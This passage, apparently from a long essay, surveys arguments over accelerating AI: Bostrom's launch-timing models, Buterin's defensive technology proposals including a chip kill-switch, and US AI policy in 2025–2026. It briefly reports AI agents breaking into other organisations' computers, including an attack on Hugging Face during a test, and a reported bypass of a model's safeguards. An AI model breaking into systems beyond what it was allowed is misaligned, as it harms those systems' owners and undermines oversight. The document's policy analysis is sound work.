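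Bostrom also allows for the possibility that extra years are worth less to people who already have many. Few of us would toss a coin to decide between doubling our remaining years and dying on the spot. He uses a γ of 0.26 for years of life, a typical value in studies by health economists, which makes the recommended delays somewhat longer. But this value is only mildly cautious. Leaving discounting aside, a woman with that γ and 40 years to live would accept a coin toss between living 102 more years and dying immediately, which many people would refuse.

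### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to progress unevenly. Researchers can study only weaker systems until a superintelligence exists, but then they can test it in confinement and use it to help with their work. He therefore assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, after which progress slows because the easy problems have been solved.

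On these assumptions, the best plan is usually to pause for some months or a few years between building the system and deploying it. In many cases it is also best to build the system faster, so that the period of rapid safety progress begins sooner. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

In another version, researchers don't know how dangerous the system is but can test it repeatedly. The best policy is to launch soon if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. The tests Bostrom imagines can identify a terrible system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk, and they help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

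This advice is more cautious than e/acc, but it assumes that a superintelligence is harmless until somebody deploys it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test rather than after a release. Li Gan's model of a pause leads to the opposite advice, because a late pause exposes us to an AI that is already dangerous. The advice also requires a company to stop when it has the most to lose by stopping. Bostrom would like the leading developer to use up its lead working on safety, but he notes that any lead is now only a few months.

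Bostrom is wary of government-imposed pauses. If one came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Research might move to military projects or less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI leapt ahead when it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. These dangers are plausible, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are. He says that the paper does not by itself support any particular policy, and that the models assume someone controls the timing of superintelligence when in fact nobody does.

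A breakthrough against ageing that didn't need superintelligence would also change Bostrom's advice. If people became confident that the death rate from ageing would soon fall by 90%, most of them could wait 50 years for a much safer launch. This is a good reason to fund ageing research now, whatever one thinks about AI.

### Who is left out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the position abhorrent, although few thinkers have influenced his views on AI as much as Bostrom. He objects that the paper ignores everyone who might live after us. Bostrom openly acknowledges this and leaves that analysis for later, but Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion while others act on it.

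Bostrom has responded to similar criticism by saying that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible moral view, and that working out what each part implies is worthwhile. He adds that governments already give much more weight to their present citizens than to people in the distant future. This is a fair defence of writing the paper, but it also means that the result is not Bostrom's final verdict on when to launch.

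Even a little concern for later generations greatly changes the result. If the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, launching after 9.4 years gives people alive now about 910 more years on average, with a 19% risk of extinction. If they were willing to give up a tenth of those years, they could wait nearly 20 years, and the risk would fall to about 6%.

Häggström also doubts that most people care about their own lifespans as much as the models assume. If you asked someone what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he thinks she would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Bostrom does consider people's concern for one another, but he expects their wishes roughly to cancel out, since a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they may want an earlier one for hers. That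 may be true within families, but the wish that humanity should continue doesn't cancel out in this way, because it gives both old and young a reason for caution.

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that his probability of doom could stand for the *share* of people who die. By his first calculation, we should then favour a launch that was certain to kill a random 96% of humanity and give the survivors 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would consider this monstrous, even though it would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56. We can't judge from an average whether it is acceptable to kill some people for the benefit of others.

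### The question of consent

Häggström argues that superintelligence, like surgery, needs informed consent. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient against her will wrongs her, even if the operation was likely to lengthen her life. Häggström accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he proposes that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He says that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent, and calls the omission a sign of a "shockingly elitist mindset".

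An accelerationist can reply that nobody has consented to a delay either. About 62 million people die each year, and some of them would gladly take the risk. Governments also expose people to dangers such as traffic and air pollution without each person's consent. But these dangers are limited, and voters can change the rules if they find the dangers too great. A company also may not give an experimental drug to someone who has refused it, even if the trial would save many lives.

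Consent matters more because people's interests conflict. Suppose again that the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. By Bostrom's formula, a woman of 80 with eight years left should want to launch today, while a man of 20 with sixty years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom recognises this conflict and suggests giving extra weight to people who are old, ill or poor, which would favour an earlier launch. That is a reasonable proposal to put to the public, but young people should still have a say in whether to risk their lives.

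A majority might agree to take the risk. Jones's model suggests that poor people have more to gain from it, and most of the world's people are poor by American standards. But they would need good reason to believe that they would receive the cures and the wealth. At present, as Growiec and Prettner point out, a few political leaders and heads of AI companies are likely to make the decision, and their careers suggest that they are unusually willing to take risks.

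## Vitalik Buterin's alternative: choosing which technologies to speed up

Jones and Bostrom ask how much danger we should accept in exchange for faster AI. Vitalik Buterin, who created Ethereum, thinks we should also ask which technologies to speed up. In November 2023 he published "My techno-optimism", an essay that Fortune (2023) describes as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin calls his proposal d/acc, and the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, without giving more power to a central authority.

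Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours in 2024, said the essay might be the only thing that both Andreessen and the account AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had recommended on Twitter.

### The bear and the fork

Buterin illustrates his view with three cartoons of a boy on a road. In the accelerationist's cartoon, a bear is chasing the boy towards a bright castle, so he should run. In the pessimist's, there is no bear and the road leads to a dark castle, so he should stop. In Buterin's own, the bear is back but the road forks, and only one branch leads to the bright castle.

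Buterin agrees with e/acc that stagnation is dangerous, and thinks even a ten-year delay to technology would be very harmful. He told Wiblin that Germany was a much better place to live in 1955 than in 1930, despite the Second World War. This is good evidence that progress can outweigh terrible setbacks, as long as some people survive them.

Buterin treats AI as an exception because he isn't sure what to compare it with. If AI resembles the printing press, people will probably adapt to it and be glad they did. If it resembles a new and more intelligent species, the precedents are much worse, because such species have often replaced earlier ones. He put the chance of a terrible outcome at about 10% in 2023 and 8% or 9% a year later. In Jones's model with a γ of 2, that risk would be worth taking if AI doubled how long people live, but not if it only sped up growth.

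Buterin also fears futures in which humans survive but no longer matter. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) reproduces his comparison of a superintelligence that takes orders from people to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old. The adult could probably persuade the child to sign a paper setting him free.

### Differential technological development

The idea behind d/acc is older than e/acc. In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and four colleagues developed the idea into advice for governments and research funders, and distinguished three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology safer, as automatic shutdown does for a nuclear reactor. Defensive technologies protect people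 from the dangerous technology's effects. Substitutes provide the same benefits with less danger, as solar panels can when they replace coal.

The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than their speed. Suppose small groups will be able to engineer a deadly virus in 2035, but a system for making vaccines within weeks won't be ready until 2040. That leaves five dangerous years. Speeding up all technology by two years would move the dates to 2033 and 2038, leaving the gap unchanged. Speeding up only the vaccine system by two years would shorten the gap to three years. Delaying the ability to engineer the virus by two years would have the same effect, but it would require the power to stop people, which Buterin is reluctant to give anyone.

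Ord's case for differential progress also includes better laws and moral attitudes. Buterin concentrates on things that engineers can build, partly because he wants to give them something to do. He thinks the AI safety movement mostly tells developers to stop, while e/acc tells them they are already heroes. He wants them to build profitable things but be much more selective about which ones.

### Attack and defence

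Political scientists have long argued that wars are more likely when attacking is easier than defending. In 1978 Robert Jervis added that it also matters whether countries can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A country that can buy weapons useful only for defence can make itself safer without frightening its neighbours.

Buterin extends this idea to forms of government. Switzerland's mountains make it hard to invade, and he thinks this helped it stay free and decentralised. On the open steppe, where conquest was easy, people had to dominate others or submit to them. He wants technology to make the whole world more like Switzerland.

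Buterin also wants defensive technologies to be decentralised, so that ordinary people can own, inspect and repair them, because a defence can give its owner power over others. A medieval castle, for example, was an excellent defence, but it also helped its lord rule the peasants outside.

Clean indoor air fits this description very well. In *d/acc*, a follow-up to the first essay, Buterin (2025) imagines a pandemic in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, and people carry testers that detect the virus. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if infected, and the disease disappears within two months.

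Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If filters cut this number to 1.5, the disease still spreads. If masks and staying at home then prevent 40% of the remaining infections, the number falls to 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. Neither measure would be enough alone. In the interview Buterin also imagined a much worse disease, which each person passes to 18 others. Stopping it would require preventing more than 94% of infections, which would probably take vaccines as well.

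Air filters pass Buterin's test easily because they are hard to use to hurt anyone. The main obstacle is cost. He thinks many measures of this kind could be carried out without coercion, for perhaps $5 billion of public money. That is about $800 for each of the roughly six million commercial buildings in the United States. The total might pay for research and for good ventilation in the most crowded rooms, but not everywhere.

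Buterin wants open instructions that would let any modern hospital make vaccines. Vaccines save lives, but an army that has vaccinated its own soldiers can release a disease more safely. Vaccine research can also produce dangerous knowledge by accident. In 2001, Australian scientists who were trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice reported that they had created a form of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice. A committee that sorted research by its purpose would have approved the project.

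Secure software is a more complicated case, because the tools that find bugs help both sides. Suppose a program has 100 bugs, and that attackers and defenders search for them independently with equally good tools. The defenders mend every bug they find, so the attackers can use only those that the defenders miss:

| Share of bugs each side finds | Bugs the attackers can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
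| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

Better tools therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described in 2019. The same technology can favour attack in one decade and defence in the next, so a funder who judged it too early would choose wrongly. The table is also accurate only if defenders fix the flaws they find, but many hospitals and factories run old software that nobody updates.

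Buterin puts more hope in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its designers specified. This helps defenders far more than attackers, though a proof can't protect against a mistake in the specification or an employee who gives away a password.

### Sorting technologies in advance

Buterin admits his categories are imperfect. He classes nuclear weapons as offensive and nuclear power as neutral. Nielsen, a scientist who admires the essay, expects it to be very difficult to sort technologies this way because most have both offensive and defensive uses. Many countries with nuclear weapons call them defensive, and a country can cause deaths by withholding a vaccine, which is a defensive technology.

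Even equipment that only protects people can make an attack more likely. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit defences against nuclear missiles. Each feared that the other might strike first if it could block retaliation.

These cases don't make the idea useless. A research funder who can't classify every technology may still be confident that work on clean air is safer than experiments that make viruses more contagious. It is enough to get the clear cases right and be careful with the rest. Nielsen's deeper worry is that there may be "recipes for ruin", technologies that are easy to make once somebody knows how and powerful enough to destroy civilisation. If they exist, good defences might not save us, and the only protection would be never to discover them. Buterin's plan is mostly about building, so it offers little against this danger.

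General-purpose AI is the hardest technology to classify, because a model that finds a weakness in a bank's software can help the bank fix it or help a thief exploit it, and nobody can tell from the chips or training data which will happen. Buterin therefore sorts AI by how people control it rather than by its purpose. He favours AI that extends a person's abilities and responds to them at every step, and opposes AI that pursues goals by itself. In the long run, he hopes brain-computer interfaces will join humans and machines closely enough for people to stay in charge.

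This is a clearer test than asking whether a model is defensive, but competition discourages companies from meeting it. A company whose agents work through the night will usually beat one whose AI often stops to ask for instructions. OpenAI's agents were working by themselves when they attacked Hugging Face. Criminals can also use an obedient tool as effectively as legitimate businesses can.

### Who chooses, and who pays

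If nobody can foresee which technologies will help, a minister for defensive technology may choose badly because, as Hayek argued, knowledge is dispersed across society. Buterin agrees and would leave the choice to many people. But markets won't choose well either, because safety is often a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay. For example, a café owner who filters the air also protects her customers' families, who pay her nothing. Nielsen notes that the makers of Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the vaccines' value, and thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. He asks how the market should change, and finds no answer in Buterin's 2023 essay.

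One of Buterin's answers is quadratic funding, in which a pool of money tops up small donations. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

total = (√*c*<sub>1</sub> + √*c*<sub>2</sub> + … + √*c*<sub>*n*</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

The project gets $10,000 if a hundred people give $1 each, but only $100 if one person gives $100. When the pool is too small, every project gets proportionally less. The method rewards wide support without letting officials pick the winners. However, Buterin concedes that it can become a popularity contest, in which well-known apps get more money than the obscure software they depend on. In a newer scheme, "deep funding", jurors compare pairs of projects and competing AI models extend their judgements to thousands of others.

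He also tried letting people pay to take money away from projects they considered harmful. Many participants hated it. Buterin concluded that decentralised groups are much worse at punishing harm than at rewarding benefits. This helps explain why d/acc is more convincing when it speeds technologies up than when it slows them down. A thousand donors can fund air filters without anyone's permission, and it does little harm if half of them choose badly, but preventing a dangerous technology requires stopping everyone who wants to build it.

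### If there isn't enough time

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people worried about AI safety. They said his defences might take decades to build, whereas superintelligence might be six years away. If so, they argued, we also have to slow down dangerous technologies. In 2025 he responded with two proposals.

Buterin would begin with legal liability, which Verdon also favours. He would place it on the people who use an AI and on the companies that build it or offer it as a service. He prefers this to rules like California's failed bill SB-1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. DeepSeek soon announced a leading model that had cost only about $6 million, though that figure left out earlier research.

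Buterin's most original suggestion is to make people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A laboratory that owned a machine for making DNA would then have a strong reason to secure it before anything went wrong. We already expect gun owners to lock up their guns, so the idea is familiar, even if it seems harsh on the victims of a break-in. Liability would work better for large companies than for a village clinic, which can't afford a security team.

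If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received three signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so no government could exempt its army. Laptops and phones would be unaffected.

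If the world's computing power doubles every year, a 90% cut sets it back a little over three years, and a 99% cut between six and seven. Buterin thinks one year of emergency effort can achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency. The speed of Covid-19 vaccine development gives this some support. But safety researchers also need computers, and a cut this deep would take away most of theirs. If they learned nothing during the pause, the pause could make matters worse, as in Gan's model.

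Requiring all three signatures also lets any one of the bodies shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. A government that gained control of one could use that threat as blackmail. If two signatures out of three were enough, no single body would have this power, but two would have to agree to start a pause.

Buterin himself had told Wiblin that if the world built the machinery to stop superintelligence, people would try to seize it and use it against technologies they disliked, such as genetic enhancement. His design reduces this danger because the switch can only turn off large AI computers. Some danger remains, since much of medicine and science will depend on those computers by then. Armies, which he considers the most likely source of an AI disaster, would also have strong reasons to demand chips without the switch.

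### The debate with Verdon

In March 2026, Buterin and Verdon debated their proposals for just over an hour and a half with Eddy Lazzarin of a16z crypto and Shaw Walters, founder of the software company Eliza Labs. According to the chapter list in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), they spent about eight minutes on whether to slow AI down and 18 on open-source software, open hardware and AI that runs on people's own devices.

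They both want technology to advance, think openly available AI can keep power from concentrating, and fear a world in which a few companies or officials control AI. Buterin said in the debate that AI in the wrong hands could be catastrophic, but the danger that keeps him awake at night, Coinlive reports, is permanent authoritarian control. Past tyrannies had weaknesses and left some people a way to escape, and he thinks AI surveillance could close these gaps. In his 2023 essay, he wrote that dictators have always needed soldiers willing to obey, and that an army of robots would remove this check.

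Verdon and Buterin disagree mainly about whether people can steer technological progress. According to *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI’s Power Monopoly?*, Verdon thinks broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than regulation or clever design can concentrate it. Decentralised safeguards may be too slow, since AI changes within weeks and online communities can take weeks to gather enough votes to decide anything. If careful developers stop to build safeguards, less scrupulous ones may overtake them.

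That last point is a serious objection to any slowdown by one country or company. Buterin's pause is meant to avoid it by applying to everyone equally. He rejects Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States should race ahead and then force China to accept limits. But the objection still stands for now, because nobody has yet persuaded the rival governments to install the chips.

Buterin's reply to the claim that faster growth spreads power is stronger. He told Wiblin that if all AI developers grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same, but if developers grow faster as they become more powerful, the leader's advantage increases. Suppose two companies have capability scores of 2 and 1, and each grows every year by 10% for each point it has. The leader grows by 20% in the first year and its rival by 10%. After five years the leader is about 4.6 times as capable.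 If AI helps to build better AI, something like this may happen, and general acceleration would only make it happen sooner. Verdon needs some reason to expect rivals to catch up, such as leaks, imitation or freely available models.

Buterin also answers people who want decentralised AI but don't care whether it favours attack or defence. They may prevent one particular group from taking over, he says, but where attacking is easy, frightened people will eventually accept a protector who never gives up power. In polls he ran on Twitter, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years for everyone to letting a single group monopolise it with a ten-year lead, whichever of nine groups he named. Nielsen points out that Buterin's followers are unusually hostile to central control. The polls also left out the option Verdon wants, development with neither a delay nor a monopoly.

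Decentralised defence needs a lot of information, which creates its own surveillance problem. Testing sewage and indoor air for viruses means monitoring people, and the data would be useful to a tyrant. Buterin hopes to protect it with zero-knowledge proofs, a kind of cryptography that lets someone prove a fact without revealing anything else. In its notes, *Vitalik's Balance of Power and Open Stack Essays*, a Yak Collective reading group interprets his later essays as accepting that individuals will become more dangerous and trying to offset this with surveillance that communities run and can check for themselves. By May 2026, in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande were discussing "sanctuary technology", systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

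Hardware is the most awkward subject for both Buterin and Verdon. According to *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, the best e/acc criticism of Buterin is that blockchains and online voting can't change who owns the chips. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them, and few organisations can afford that many. Open hardware would valuably let people check that a chip contains no hidden spying device, but they would still need a factory to make chips from the published design. The criticism applies to Verdon too, because open competition can't spread power very far if nearly all the competitors depend on Nvidia and TSMC.

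However, Buterin's emergency pause depends on this concentration. Governments could put a switch in every industrial AI chip only because so few companies make these chips. If thousands of small factories could make them, as a believer in decentralisation might wish, some would leave the switch out.

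## Acceleration as United States policy, 2025 to 2026

Buterin's emergency pause would need the most powerful governments to agree to slow down, but in January 2025 the American government committed itself to the opposite. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had made companies report safety tests of their most powerful models. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), ordering officials to undo anything done under Biden's order that stood in the way of a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

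Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He also said a new industrial revolution would never come if regulation deterred innovators from taking risks (VOA, *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*). This is close to what e/acc writers say, but Vance also cautioned other countries against working on AI with "hostile foreign adversaries" (Stancy, 2025, *'Deregulatory flavor'*).

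That rivalry dominates the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. In its preface, Trump calls technological dominance "a national security imperative". In the introduction, his advisers compare the contest to the space race and write that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits, as ITPro's *Does the US AI Action Plan add up* reports. The official summary of *America's AI Action Plan* promises a new era of human flourishing, but "for the American people", and it justifies speed by the risk that someone else might win.

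### The race as a game

Suppose that America and China each choose whether to race or to hold back. These invented figures show how good each outcome is for Americans, and the Chinese face the same choice in reverse:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 4 | 0 |
| America races | 5 | 1 |

Whatever China does, America scores one point more by racing than by holding back. The same is true of China, so both race and score 1 point each, although they would have scored 4 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If it describes the real situation, each government is reasonable to race, but the race is bad for both countries. This is very different from the e/acc view that speed is good for everyone.

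The table also leaves out the danger of AI. Suppose that racing, whether by one side or both, has a 40% chance of ending in a catastrophe worth 0 to both. Racing alone is then worth 3 to America instead of 5, and a race between the two is worth 0.6 instead of 1. America should still race if China does, since 0.6 is better than 0. But if China holds back, America should too, because 4 is better than 3. If America is unsure what China will do, it should hold back when it thinks the chance that China will hold back is above 37.5%. With these figures, holding back becomes America's better response to Chinese restraint once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 20%.

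So "we must race because they will" can be good advice in both games, but a trustworthy promise from China would make no difference in the prisoner's dilemma. It would matter in the more dangerous game, so inspectors who could check that both sides were keeping their word would be very useful there.

The 2026 talks between the United States and China are some evidence of how the two governments view their competition over AI. In September the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that he gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders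 had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

A government that intended to race might say all this too, since talking would not oblige it to slow down. But the talks show that neither government treats every form of restraint as surrender. The two governments could also agree on some limits without slowing down, as Biden and Xi did in 2024 when they said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Hine and Floridi (2025), in *Winning the AI Race?*, add that the two countries depend on each other for semiconductors and rare earths, which may make some cooperation unavoidable. That dependence would also give each side a way to punish the other for cheating.

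The comparison with the space race is misleading in one respect. Americans knew they had won that race when Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon, but nobody has said what would count as winning the AI race, so the argument could justify hurrying indefinitely.

The Action Plan also calls for stricter enforcement of the export controls that keep advanced AI chips out of China. Slowing China's AI development makes sense if the aim is to stay ahead. But if any slowing of AI causes deaths, as Andreessen holds, then export controls must cause deaths in China, where probably a fifth of the patients waiting for new cures live. An accelerationist can answer that a world led by the Chinese Communist Party would be less free, and that freedom is worth the delay. That may be right, but an accelerationist who gives this answer concedes that something can matter more than speed.

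### State laws and campaign money

Congress has passed little legislation on AI, so the states have written most of the rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that start-ups could not cope with fifty different sets of rules and that the confusion would help China. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state enforcement from the bill.

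Opposition to the ban was weaker than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn failed.

The ban also fits badly with the founding notes of e/acc. Verdon and bayeslord want a society to try many things and keep what works, and states do that when they pass different laws. Illinois, for example, will require large AI developers to have independent audits every year from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. If the audits waste money, other states can decline to copy them. Supporters of a ban could reply that a large state like California effectively makes rules for the whole country, because no company can afford to leave it. This is a good argument for a single national law, but the House bill offered no national safety rules to replace the state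 rules it would have blocked.

Trump tried again in December 2025 with the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president can't repeal state laws, so the order relies on lawsuits and threats to withhold federal money. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that whether the government may attach such conditions to a grant depends partly on the statute authorizing it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. In June 2026, members of both parties circulated a draft bill that would temporarily suspend certain state laws and create a federal framework.

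The industry had begun to spend money on elections. In August 2025 donors including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, who had sponsored a state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Anthropic responded in February 2026 by giving $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want safeguards.

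### Two models withdrawn

The administration's attitude began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was extremely good at hacking. On 2 June Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which are powerful enough to be "covered". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Under one clause, nothing in this section of the order authorises compulsory licensing. The lobbying firm BGR notes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that a draft rejected in May had allowed up to 90 days, and that some in the industry wanted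 14.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department probably relied on export regulations, which treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Under these regulations, officials can impose a licence requirement by sending a letter. They had used such letters to stop chip sales to China, but never before to control access to an AI model. Rozenshtein finds the legal theory plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet is an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend the controls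 to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", said a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone make a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only a few minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other companies' public models could also find.

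The government lifted the restrictions at the end of June, and Anthropic restored general access on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the company promised to let federal authorities test future models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious such flaws are. OpenAI also restricted a release at the government's request. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and the wider launch had to wait for approval in July.

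The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because companies have seen what happens to those that refuse. The administration finished designing the scheme in August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the scheme covered. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals "almost vibes-based", PYMNTS reports.

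These weeks also test the argument from rivalry. If America could not risk any delay, its officials should never have switched off two of the best American models. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could hand a victory to Chinese competitors, and the think tank CEPA says those competitors did gain ground. But the withdrawal lasted 19 days, and few people would say it lost America the race. Sacks and his former colleagues evidently believed that a serious security flaw could justify a short delay, even with China close behind. People who want to slow AI for safety make the same kind of judgement, though about other dangers and longer delays.

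The withdrawal also shows that a lack of rules doesn't necessarily leave companies free. Anthropic had no licensing law to obey, but also no published standard it could meet to get its models back. Only days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A careful accelerationist should want that protection at least as much as Amodei does.

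### The accord and its auditors

On 29 September Trump gathered the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei called the accord only a start.

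The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to some with a government task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review compliance |

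Stan points out that the promises are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. The companies will also choose the auditors, who may hesitate to criticise a client that can replace them. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave their best rating to thousands of risky mortgage investments and were paid by the banks selling them.

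Even so, outside auditors with access to a company's systems could find problems that its own staff have missed or would rather not report. Verdon predicted that auditors would appear because customers wanted proof of safety. In this case, political pressure led the companies to promise to hire them, though some might have done so anyway.

### How much of this came from e/acc

The policy's language overlaps with Andreessen's. In his June 2023 essay, he called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all and urged the West to pursue "absolute global dominance" itself. Trump's order used a similar phrase 19 months later. The overlap doesn't show that Andreessen inspired the order, because American officials had worried about Chinese AI for years, and the Biden administration had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022.

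The personal connections are easier to establish. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen's firm and became a White House adviser on AI. Scott Kupor, a former managing partner there, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the December deadlines. The campaign against state laws has the clearest link to a prominent e/acc supporter, since Andreessen's firm lobbied for federal pre-emption and helped pay for Leading the Future. But OpenAI, Google and Meta also wanted relief from state laws, and had commercial reasons unrelated to e/acc.

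Supporters of fast, lightly regulated AI disagreed about the events of 2026. Sacks defended the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, accusing the company of putting a consumer product before safety, and later said the accord showed that companies were "accepting responsibility". R Street, a free-market think tank, attacked the withdrawal in *The Fable Fiasco*, arguing that all software has flaws that need fixing and asking whether the government could now shut down an AI company's products whenever somebody found one.

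R Street's position is closer to the founding notes of e/acc. A secret system for approving models seems a step towards Verdon's "darkest timeline" of joint control by officials and a few companies. The events of 2026 seem to support his warnings about concentrated power more than his claim that nobody can stop progress, since one letter stopped two leading models within hours.

### What voters want

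Americans are much less enthusiastic about rapid AI development than their government is. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% preferred that AI be developed as quickly as possible.

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on the data centres that AI needs, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Capital B reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers* that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

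These votes were about local projects rather than acceleration itself. A voter may be glad that AI is helping to design new drugs and still not want gas turbines behind her house. Local voters also bear most of the harms of a data centre while people everywhere share the benefits, so they may reject projects that would do more good than harm overall. The votes still matter to accelerationists because the Action Plan depends on a vast expansion of power generation, and some people will have to live near the new plants.

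Many people who voted against data centres may simply have rejected a bad deal. A company that paid for its own power lines and lowered the town's electricity bills might win the next vote.
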